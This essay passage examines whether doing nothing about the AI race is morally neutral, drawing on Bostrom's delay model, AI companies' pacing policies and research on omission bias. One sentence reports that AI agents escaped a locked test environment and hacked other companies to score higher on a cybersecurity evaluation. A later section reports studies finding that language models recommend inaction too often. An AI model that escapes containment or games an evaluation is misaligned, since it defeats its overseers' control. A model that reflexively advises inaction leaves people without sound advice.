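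She also can't assume that the result will suit everybody if companies exercise their rights. Acemoglu and Lensman, two economists at MIT, find that firms adopt a technology inefficiently when they don't bear all the damage it does to society. In their model, regulating every sector alike helps but generally doesn't fully correct this.

Reversibility looks more promising as common ground, because people with very different ethics can all want to keep the chance to correct a mistake. A commenter on *Bostrom Goes Unheard* wrote that overshooting on caution would be far better than undershooting, since humanity would have a thousand years to correct an overshoot. Emre Kaplan similarly argued to Barnett in February 2024 that the changes AI brings will very likely be irreversible, so taking more time to think makes humanity less likely to get stuck with a poor outcome. He would value a 2% better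 chance of reaching a utopia, rather than mediocrity, far above reaching it ten years sooner.

Barnett replied that every action is in some sense irreversible and that a general rule of delaying large changes would have delayed the Industrial Revolution. Another participant answered that caution could still have been the right attitude beforehand, even though the revolution's success is easy to see in hindsight. That seems fair. If Britain had industrialised later, the world could presumably still have become rich, whereas humanity can't recover from extinction.

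But even if humanity can reverse a delay, the deaths that occur during it are permanent, and on a present-people view that matters a great deal. A slowdown might also be hard to undo for political reasons. Barnett and Nora Belrose both fear that a long-term ban on AI progress would need a global police state to enforce it. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that such fears haven't come true for other technologies that governments have restricted. This is somewhat reassuring about a ban that works about as well as other regulations do, but less so about one that has to prevent nearly all violations for decades.

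The other options are also only partly reversible. A developer can restart training after a halt, but it may not regain its place in the race. A foundation can stop a grant, but researchers can't take back results they have published. A government that refuses to regulate this year can change its mind next year, unless someone has built a superintelligence by then. Waiting may also make it harder to act. Some people want to pause only when AI reaches human level, because they think it won't be catastrophically dangerous before then and could help with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argues that this would be harder than pausing as soon as possible.

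Of the three standards, reversibility gives the most useful guidance, and it gives some support to a slowdown that is short and easy to lift. Applying it means comparing what each option rules out and for whom, including the actor's own option of staying uninvolved. A foundation that keeps its money can spend it later, but it can't go back and fund research that developers needed before they released a dangerous system.

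## What inaction costs while the race continues

The faster AI changes, the more a hesitant foundation misses. The best recent measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI systems. It reported in November 2026 that the models of Anthropic, the leading AI company that makes Claude, were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. At that pace, a funder who takes a year to decide will miss nearly as much progress as people could make in two years without AI.

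Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into Anthropic's systems. If research consisted only of writing code, and Claude wrote its share instantly, the work would go five times as fast. METR's figure is less than half that, so researchers probably spend much of their time on other work, such as choosing experiments and waiting for results.

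METR's finding covers only one company, and the speed-up may not last. Current models can't build their successors without people, although Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks they may be able to soon. The time left before artificial general intelligence is very uncertain, and Bostrom runs his calculations for worlds in which it is 0, 5, 10 or 20 years away. A year's hesitation uses up half the remaining time if two years are left, but a twentieth if 20 are left.

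### What companies and governments did in 2026

Waiting would cost less if the companies were already slowing down by themselves. During 2026 they did so only a little.

In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). It dropped this promise in February 2026. An executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

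In July, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

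The statement didn't ask for a slowdown, and OpenAI, which endorsed it, said only that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need one. The case for starting early is that a slowdown needs cooperation between companies and eventually governments. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi argues that if nobody prepares for this, a slowdown will come too late or require much worse methods. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, had already gone further that month and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040.

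In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities and proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that letting others check a company's work is not the same as slowing down, and that the steps that would slow Anthropic all depend on others.

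Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk also supported Amodei but said that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins". The White House Accord on Super Intelligence did recommend steps similar to Amodei's, but it is voluntary.

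Anthropic then slowed down slightly without waiting for its rivals. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first main stage of training, by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, and had paused the general release of new frontier models. The Straits Times reports that the delay helped Anthropic move people into security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. Google, meanwhile, released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

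Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check when pretraining was due to start or when it will. It accepts that the company probably did postpone something, because Anthropic had told investors about the delay in October and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

### What one actor can change

Critics of inaction often point to the enormous stakes of the AI race. It is easy to run together three claims here:

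- The race has large effects.
- One actor's inaction has large effects.
- Those effects are bad on every moral view.

The race could have large effects even if the other two claims were false. Suppose, using invented figures, that it has a 10% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, an expected loss of 800 million lives. If a grant would lower that chance by one in a million, the expected loss from withholding it is 8,000 lives. If there is a 90% chance that another funder would pay for the same research just as soon, that loss falls to 800. If the research would make no difference, the loss from withholding the grant is zero, although the race is just as dangerous.

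Even 800 lives is a great deal for one grant, so a funder isn't excused just because her share is small. But she needs evidence that the grant would lower the risk at all, and the size of the stakes doesn't provide it. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) suggests that spreading AI safety techniques won't always reduce existential risk. Selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take more risk than is best for humanity, so they may respond to better safety techniques by launching sooner.

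A leading company can make more difference by stopping, but the size of its lead limits how much. If its closest rival carries on at the same speed, the rival reaches the same point a little later. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei says the leading US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. A US company that stopped for good might therefore delay superintelligence by about three months, and all of them stopping together might delay it by up to a year. The delay could be shorter if rivals sped up in response, or longer if they had been relying on the leader's discoveries.

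About 15 million people die in three months, by the last section's rough count, so a delay of that length is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Bostrom thinks this kind of pause is relatively attractive because it needs no regulator and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He adds that a short lead leaves little time for it.

A government may have a large effect without doing anything new. Infobae reports Amodei as saying that the US government would have to grant companies an antitrust exemption before they could coordinate on the pace of progress. If so, leaving competition law unchanged helps prevent a voluntary slowdown. It is therefore much more plausible that inaction by the US government has large effects than that inaction by most funders does.

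### What delay costs on different moral views

Moral views can disagree about whether a faster race is bad even when they agree on the facts. Bostrom's paper makes it possible to work out what a present-people view implies. While people wait for superintelligence, the average person has about a 2.5% chance of dying each year, compared with 0.07% after a successful launch. But a year's wait also gives researchers time to make the launch safer. The delay that maximises life expectancy is

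t = (1/r) × ln[p(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1)],

where p is the chance that launching today would kill everyone, and m0 and m1 are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch. The rate of safety progress is r, and if research removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, it is best to launch at once. The table gives the best delay in years for some sample values.

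| Risk of launching today | Research removes 1% of the remaining risk a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |

If the risk is 20% and research halves it every year, launching immediately would be a serious mistake, and a government that allowed it would be failing its citizens. If the risk is 5% and research removes only a tenth of it each year, waiting loses more lives than it saves. Very slow research favours an early launch because waiting barely reduces the risk, and very fast research makes a long wait unnecessary.

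Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, when researchers can study the finished system, and then to slow down as they use up the easy improvements. He therefore favours developing AGI quickly and being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. In many of his scenarios, the best launch date is earlier than the one that would occur by default.

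Amodei likewise thinks that safety research needs real systems to study, and that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. But he thinks researchers could learn an almost endless amount from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. So he and Bostrom partly disagree about when extra time is most valuable. If Amodei is right, a government that waits for artificial general intelligence before it acts will waste some of the most useful years.

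People alive today also have different interests. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose from an early launch, and many of them can't wait for a safer one. Young people with comfortable lives have more reason to wait. Bostrom finds that giving priority to the worst off shortens the best delay.

He notes that the risk in his simplest model can also stand for the share of humanity that a launch is expected to kill. Read that way, the model would favour killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for another 1,400 years, since that averages 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400) and people now have only 40 years left on average. A rights-based view would forbid this, and most people would surely reject it too.

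In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom accepts that the present-people view may be only part of a more plausible ethics, or one caucus in a "moral parliament". That is a sensible way to use the paper's results. But the strict robustness test would let this caucus veto any slowdown that it expected to lead to more deaths, regardless of the other caucuses' views.

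On a total view, waiting does much less harm, because deaths from old age don't threaten humanity's future. The relevant risk is that something else destroys humanity before a superintelligence can help prevent it. In Binder's model, as Bostrom summarises it, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals this background risk. Suppose the background risk is 0.1% a year, and a year of research would lower the risk from AI from 10% to 9%. Waiting is then clearly right on a total view, but launching is better on a present-people view, because the wait takes about two percentage points off the average person's chance of survival and the research adds back only one.

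A total view needn't always favour delay. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) argues that delaying superintelligence tends to reduce total existential risk if the risk from AI is high compared with all other existential risks combined, and to increase it otherwise. Given this uncertainty, McAleese recommends actions considered robustly positive in the paper, such as AI safety research, AI governance and reducing all sources of existential risk, rather than doing nothing.

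An attempt to slow AI can also backfire in ways that count against it on nearly any view, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen. A pause that comes too early could leave people less willing to accept a later one that would do more good. Development could move to less careful countries or to the military. Computing hardware could keep improving during a pause, making progress afterwards sudden and more dangerous. Bostrom concludes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

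Critics of the strict test can accept all this, because their objection requires only that inaction can be very bad on some serious views. The danger from AI makes that plausible for governments, and for funders with a good chance of supporting research that nobody else would pay for.

### "Inaction is not neutral" as a reason to race

An AI company can use the critics' point to justify staying in the race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped an earlier promise to pause, argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards. It says the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible ones could no longer do safety research. Amodei similarly writes that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves the technology to authoritarian powers.

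Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, uses Bostrom's argument similarly in *Import AI 445*. The heading of Clark's summary, "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", is much more definite than Bostrom's paper.

Anthropic is right that a company's pause can have bad effects, but racing can too, so the company has to compare the two. The comparison favours racing only if the company's rivals would continue without it, they would be less careful, and its own participation doesn't speed them up too much.

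In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company shows that good safety practices are possible and puts pressure on others to adopt them. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead, and that being ahead also accelerates the field, but he thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi replies that racing to superintelligence in order to race to the top encourages other companies to do both, and that this isn't worth it if the "top" isn't safe enough.

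A careful company could still do harm. Suppose its research and the example it sets lower the risk of catastrophe from 12% to 10%, but its participation also brings superintelligence forward by a year. In that extra year, researchers would have lowered the risk by three percentage points. Without the company, the risk would have been 9%, so it has made the world less safe even though its own models are safer than its rivals'.

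Many companies can make the same argument, but at most one can be right that it is the most careful. Even a company that is right faces the objection from the arms trader's case, that a rival's willingness to do harm doesn't make it acceptable to do the harm oneself.

Axios compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by racing whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone slow down. If the comparison is right, the argument justifies at most refusing to slow down alone. It gives no reason to oppose a slowdown that binds everyone, and a company that relies on it should ask for one.

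Amodei has called for legislation to control the pace of AI development, but he regards stopping or pausing it as "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is the danger that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, which a verified international agreement could reduce. He also argues that AI will bring great benefits and believes companies can build it safely.

Anthropic's policy does contain some promises that depend on its rivals. The company will delay development for the sake of safety if it has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It also promises to match its competitors' safeguards, and to delay until it can, if all those with such models can strongly argue that they have contained the risk of catastrophe. With companies only a few months apart, Anthropic will seldom have clear evidence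 of a large lead, and a single careless rival would release it from the promise to match the others. (These terms come from version 3.0 of the policy, which Anthropic had revised three times by the end of May.)

The delay in November suggests that a company can do more by itself than this argument implies. Anthropic postponed its next model by six weeks while its rivals carried on, and said it would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by January. This is much less than a full pause, but a company that can wait that long can't claim that competition leaves it no choice.

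Companies also profit from continuing, which makes them poor judges of how much good their participation does. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei called for a slower pace in September, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf doesn't think the industry should police itself.

Anthropic's policy includes a partial check on such reasoning. If the company decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because its rivals pose similar risks, it must publish a comparison with those rivals. It must also report any benefits of continuing and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must join its executives in approving the report. Outside reviewers may criticise the reasoning, but under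 this policy they can't stop the company from going ahead.

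## Is the preference for inaction a bias or a judgement?

If profit can bias companies towards continuing the AI race, people deciding whether to intervene may be biased towards doing nothing. Psychologists have found that people often stick with a default or avoid acting when the merits of the options give them no reason to. Someone who uses a moral robustness test to reject one intervention after another may therefore be rationalising a reluctance she would have felt anyway.

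A preference for inaction could come from status quo bias or from omission bias, which is a tendency to judge harm from action worse than equal harm from inaction when this is a mistake. The two biases usually favour the same option, but not when keeping the status quo requires action, as it does for a foundation that has to sign a renewal every year.

### Experiments on defaults and omissions

*Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (Samuelson and Zeckhauser, 1988) reported the first controlled experiments on status quo bias. Participants were given different versions of the same imaginary decisions. One question asked how a highway commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. The neutral version listed four possible splits. In the other versions, the commission already used one of the splits, and participants could keep it or change it. Across six questions with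 four options each, 14 of the 24 options were significantly more popular as the status quo than as an alternative to it.

Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions online with two groups of Americans (311 and 316 people). They found the bias again for the highway budget, an investment portfolio and a choice between college jobs. On the budget question, the odds of choosing a given split were at least about 2.5 times as high when it was the status quo. But they found little sign of the bias when participants chose the colour of a new car.

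The exception suggests that part of the preference is reasonable. A buyer can change the colour by telling the dealer and knows what she will get, while someone who changes jobs has to move house and may dislike the new colleagues. Participants may have considered such drawbacks even when the question didn't mention them. These drawbacks can't fully explain the preference, because the investment question said that taxes and commissions on any change would be insignificant, and people still tended to keep what they had.

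Defaults also affect choices outside the laboratory. Xiao and colleagues describe a comparison of car insurance in two American states. In Pennsylvania, drivers had a full right to sue after an accident and could give it up for a lower premium, and 75% kept it. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay extra for the same right, and only 20% bought it.

Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied omission bias in *Reluctance to vaccinate* (1990). They asked people to imagine that a flu would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and that a vaccine would prevent the flu but would kill some children. Anyone who only wanted to keep a child alive would accept a vaccine that killed 9 in 10,000. Many participants wouldn't, and the reluctant ones tolerated a risk of only about 5 in 10,000 on average. Participants were even more reluctant when told that some children were especially vulnerable to the vaccine but no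 available test could identify them, although the overall risk was the same.

In *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (1991), Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Baron told participants about a tennis player who has dinner with his opponent the night before a match. The player hopes his opponent will fall ill from eating a particular salad dressing. In one ending, he recommends the dressing. In the other, the opponent orders it before the player can speak, and the player says nothing. Many participants thought the player behaved worse when he recommended the dressing, even though his intention and the result were the same.

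The vaccine experiment is better evidence of a mistake than the tennis case. The same child bears the risk of the vaccine and the larger risk of the disease, so a parent who refuses the vaccine exposes the child she wants to protect to more risk. The tennis player is more like Smith and Jones in Rachels's bath case, about which philosophers still disagree. Calling participants biased in the tennis case requires assuming that the doing/allowing distinction makes no moral difference to it.

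*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022), a meta-analysis by Siu Kit Yeung, Tijen Yay and Gilad Feldman, combined 21 samples. On average, people judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions by a little under half a standard deviation, with a wide margin of error (0.14 to 0.77). The effect was stronger for judgements about morality and blame than for decisions. This difference matters here because a funder choosing a strategy is making a decision rather than judging somebody else.

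We can't infer much from this about people who think for a long time before they decide. In the replication, each participant saw only one version of each question, so the results show that defaults influenced the group, but not which individuals they influenced. Participants typically chose within about 20 to 31 seconds of reading a scenario, whereas a foundation's board can spend months on a grant and pay critics to find flaws in its reasoning. This might remove the bias, or it might only give the board better arguments for a conclusion it had already reached.

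### Omission bias in advice from language models

A board might also ask an AI system for advice. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared the answers of four language models with those of 285 Americans on 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, explains that the models recommended doing nothing more often than people did, whether or not acting would have meant breaking a moral rule. Unlike the human participants, the models also tended to answer "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice.

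Both tendencies persisted when Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas for a second study, with 474 new participants, and when they used everyday conflicts from an online forum. They then compared three versions of the model Llama 3.1. The version its developer had trained as a chatbot had both biases. The original version had neither, nor did a version that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Training models to give answers that people rate highly may therefore have introduced the biases.

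In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 218 dilemmas, each written in two versions with opposite defaults. Several of the models were newer, though even the newest were no longer their makers' best when the paper came out. In one dilemma, a driver has badly injured a deer, and a friend can kill it to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's instruction, and in the second he will kill the deer unless the driver stops him. A model that refuses both to give the instruction and to stop the friend has favoured opposite outcomes, and its two answers share only the driver's inaction.

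The models chose inaction in both versions of a dilemma between 6% and 55% of the time. Larger models did so less often than smaller ones from the same family. For example, the rate was 49% for a small Llama model and 11% for a large one.

Inaction was also more common when moral views conflicted. Lee and colleagues selected the dilemmas by having a language model answer a larger set from five perspectives, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics, and keeping those on which at least two consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Eight of the tested models chose inaction in both versions of about 30% of these dilemmas, compared with 12% of a random sample of those left out. A board that asks such a model about a contested grant is therefore more likely to get an answer favouring inaction than if it asks about an uncontested one.

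Lee and colleagues then tried four instructions that might reduce the bias. The table gives the average results for the eight models.

| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 30% | 6% | 64% |
| Think step by step | 14% | 14% | 72% |
| State a moral principle first | 21% | 11% | 68% |
| Argue against your first answer | 40% | 5% | 54% |
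| Imagine the default reversed | 57% | 1% | 42% |

Making the models reason before they answered helped, though some of the improvement came from models that now favoured action in both versions. Telling them to imagine a reversed default, or to argue against their first answer, made things worse. The result for the reversed default is surprising, because people often recommend that exercise as a cure for this kind of bias. Both instructions required a tentative answer first, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a model may go on to rationalise that answer.

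These figures may not show omission bias. Inaction always meant answering "no", so a model that tends to answer "no" would get the same score as one that avoids action, and Cheung and colleagues had found that models do tend to answer "no". Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive even to relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". A board that uses a model would do well to ask it separately whether to approve the grant and whether to reject it. If the model answers "no" to both, its answers don't help the board decide.

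### The reversal test and the pace of AI

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias in ethical arguments. Their main example is a safe method of making people more intelligent. Many people expect that this would have bad consequences overall, perhaps because people would get bored more easily or invent deadlier weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask them whether it would be good to make everyone slightly less intelligent. Most would say no, which implies they think people now have exactly or very nearly the right amount of intelligence. Anyone who believes that should be able to explain why, and if they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

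Bostrom and Ord's test extends naturally to the speed of AI development, which they don't discuss. Someone who thinks that speeding development up and slowing it down would both be bad needs to explain why the present pace is the best one.

A simple model shows why this would be a coincidence. Suppose the present pace is 100 and the best pace is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 200, with results getting steadily worse the further the actual pace is from the best one. Speeding up to 110 and slowing down to 90 would both be harmful only if the best pace were between 95 and 105, which has a probability of 5%. For changes of 50, the range widens to between 75 and 125, and the probability rises to 25%. Bostrom and Ord similarly note that their test is less decisive for large changes. Their test is therefore a stronger objection to rejecting a slight slowdown than to rejecting a complete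 halt.

They consider four ways of explaining why the status quo might be best, or at least worth keeping. Three could apply to AI.

One reason to leave a biological trait alone, such as the size of the heart relative to the body, is that evolution may have set it at roughly the best value. Nothing comparable has set the pace of AI. That pace results from competition, investment and the supply of chips, so there is no reason to expect it to be the best for everyone. At Anthropic, at least, it has also risen with help from AI, and someone who thought the earlier pace was ideal and thinks the same of the current one has to explain why the ideal has risen too.

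A better explanation is that changing course can be difficult or expensive. Bostrom and Ord give the example of the United States, which might be right to keep its old units of measurement even though the metric system is better. A slowdown in AI would be hard to negotiate and enforce, and speeding up would require a lot of electricity and money. Someone can therefore oppose both without thinking that the present pace is ideal. According to Christian Weidemann, who discussed the test in a 2009 chapter on nanoethics, the question that matters in practice may often be whether the benefits of a change outweigh the difficulty and expense of making it. This argument for keeping the present pace gets weaker if change becomes easier, for example because countries find a reliable way to verify an agreement on chips.

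She could also argue that changing the pace is too risky. Bostrom and Ord reply that unforeseen results can be good as well as bad, so uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Keeping the present pace in an AI race is also risky, so she would have to show that changing it is worse.

The fourth is a person-affecting view, on which only people who will exist whatever we do can give us reasons. It can explain why someone doesn't want to create cleverer people. But it seldom supports keeping AI at its present pace, because what people now alive stand to gain or lose usually favours a faster or slower one.

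Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that the burden of proof in the reversal test needs clarifying, that there is a further way to meet it, and that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord think. The test may well be of limited use for judging the pace of AI, because that pace doesn't vary along a single scale. "Slower" could mean smaller training runs, longer safety tests or fewer companies. Someone who opposes both a cap on training runs and a subsidy for them may still support longer safety tests, so opposing both doesn't imply that the current pace is right.

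### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord also offer a second version, meant to account for transition costs and risks. In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and will cause mild brain damage. A permanent gene therapy can raise everyone's intelligence by just enough to compensate, and surely people should take it. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they originally were. It would be absurd to add new poison to prevent this. But if it is good to let intelligence rise then, there is a strong initial case for using the therapy even if there had never been any poison.

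A version for AI could begin with a new type of chip that is about to double the pace of development. Governments limit the size of training runs, which keeps the pace where it is now. Later the chips become unavailable, and unless governments lift the limit, progress will be only half as fast as today. Someone who would leave the limit in place at that point has good reason to support one now, while someone who would lift it can consistently go on defending the present pace.

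The second test has less force here, because lifting the limit wouldn't be absurd in the way that poisoning the water would. The gene therapy was permanent, and undoing its effects meant damaging people's brains, whereas governments often lift regulations. Bostrom and Ord allow for answers like this. If some factor were making people shorter, we might give them growth hormone, and might reasonably stop once the factor had gone.

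We can also reverse the story. Suppose an earthquake destroys several chip factories, and governments subsidise AI companies to keep the pace up. Someone who thinks the subsidies should continue after the factories reopen has a reason to support subsidies today. Each test is a challenge only to people who reject both a slowdown and acceleration, and neither test favours one of these over the other.

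### Attachment to what already exists

Some philosophers think it can be reasonable to prefer what exists because it exists. In *Rescuing Conservatism* (2011), G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something somewhat better. Someone who would happily swap a painting or a college for any slightly better one doesn't value that particular painting or college. Cohen thought this reason could be outweighed.

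Jacob Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, argued that status quo bias can sometimes be fully rational. On one account he discusses, it is rational to be biased towards existing things of value, and this bias also explains some convincing parts of ordinary morality.

Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random and could then swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may simply have grown fond of their gifts, which needn't be irrational. But they deny that this excuses a bias in ethics, where the task is to judge which option is better rather than to report what one likes. Cohen and Nebel could answer that ethical judgements should take existing value into account.

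If Cohen's argument is right, it provides a good reply to someone who compares humanity's replacement by AI with the replacement of hunter-gatherers by farmers. A person may want the existing human world to continue even if its successor would contain more happiness. But this supports inaction only for an actor who could preserve that world by doing nothing. During an AI race, a funder who cares about existing things will often have to intervene to protect them. The race, unlike a painting or a college, is not obviously something anyone should cherish. The argument therefore supports a slowdown more than it supports letting the race continue.

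The preference for inaction also depends on the value of what exists. Few people would apply it to malaria, and someone dying of a disease that AI might cure has little reason to want medicine to stay as it is. On most suffering-focused views, the fact that suffering already exists is no reason to preserve it.

### A biased rule without a biased person

The reversal tests are designed for a person who makes a single overall judgement. An actor who uses the strict robustness test makes a separate judgement for each moral view. She can pass both reversal tests even though her rule still favours whatever is already happening.

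Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the best pace is 60 on the suffering-focused view, 90 on the total view and 140 on the present-people view, and that each view ranks other paces by how close they are to its best pace. The present pace is 100. Speeding up to 110 is worse on the first two views, and slowing down to 90 is worse on the third. The actor uses the present pace as her baseline, so she rejects both changes. None of her moral views ranks 100 as best, so she has no false belief about it for the reversal test to uncover.

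If the pace had been 70, 130 or anything else between 60 and 140, she would have rejected small changes to it. Her rule keeps whatever pace history happened to produce, even though she feels no attachment to it and has weighed every view honestly.

It is a mistake to infer that someone is biased because her method favours inaction, or to defend the method by pointing out that she is careful and fair. Critics should ask why she chose this baseline and this rule. She may have a good reason, such as an agreement among funders not to impose contested changes on each other. Or the baseline may have seemed so natural that she never noticed she was choosing it, in which case a bias may have entered before the calculation began.

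A biased person can also use an unbiased rule. Maximality permits all three options in the running example. An actor who does nothing every time the rule permits other options too may well have an omission bias, even though each of her choices is permissible.

### Telling bias from principle

The simplest check for bias is to describe the same options in different words. Bostrom and Ord recall an experiment about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72% of participants chose a programme that would certainly save 200 people. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 people would die, only 22% chose it. A strategist might similarly approve of "ten more years without superintelligence" and reject "a ten-year halt to progress towards superintelligence", although both phrases describe the same policy and no moral principle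 could justify judging them differently.

A stronger check is to imagine a different default. In an example from the EA Forum's entry on the reversal test, someone thinking of moving to a new city imagines that she already lives there and asks whether she would move back. Similarly, an investor can ask whether he would buy an asset if he didn't already own it. The entry also applies the test to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people whatever experiences they like. Most people say they wouldn't plug in, but when researchers have asked people to imagine that they are already plugged in, many haven't wanted to leave.

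One could ask an opponent of an AI slowdown to imagine that countries have already agreed on one and that it works tolerably well. Would she end it to start a race like today's? A supporter could ask himself whether he would give up a safe superintelligence if the race had already produced one. This second question is of limited use because it removes the risk that made him want a slowdown. A fair reversal must keep the chances of success and disaster the same.

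It also has to keep the morally relevant facts the same, and people disagree about which facts those are. Approving a new grant and failing to cancel an old one may differ morally if the doing/allowing distinction matters. A change in a strategist's verdict therefore doesn't by itself prove she is biased. Asking about several cases is more informative. The table shows how people with different motives would probably treat the alignment research in the running example, worth (10, −2, 3), if starting and stopping the grant cost nothing.

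| What guides her | Approve it as a new grant? | Let it run if it renews automatically? | Sign a renewal every year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up the moral views' scores | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The strict test, with not funding it as the baseline | No | No | No |
| Bewley's inertia | No | Yes | Yes |
| Status quo bias | No | Yes | Yes |
| Omission bias | No | Yes | No |

Someone who sincerely applies the strict test against inaction has to cancel the research she is already funding. If she lets it run, something else is guiding her. Omission bias shows in the difference between the last two columns, since she lets the grant continue only as long as she doesn't have to do anything. (She might say that signing makes her responsible for the results. But it is her own money either way, and she could stop the payments with a phone call.)

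We can't tell from her answers whether she is showing status quo bias or Bewley's inertia, so it helps to ask about her reasons. Bewley's defence of inertia concerns a series of switches, so it doesn't apply if she knows she will only ever get one chance to switch. If she still refuses to switch and can't say why, that is some evidence of bias.

Another test is whether she applies her principle to others. A funder who declines grants because she thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it should be at least as critical of a company whose training runs endanger people. She should also be able to say in advance roughly how large a benefit would justify a given risk, and stick to that figure when a proposal meets it. If she raises the figure each time a proposal gets close, her colleagues can reasonably conclude that the principle isn't her reason for declining.
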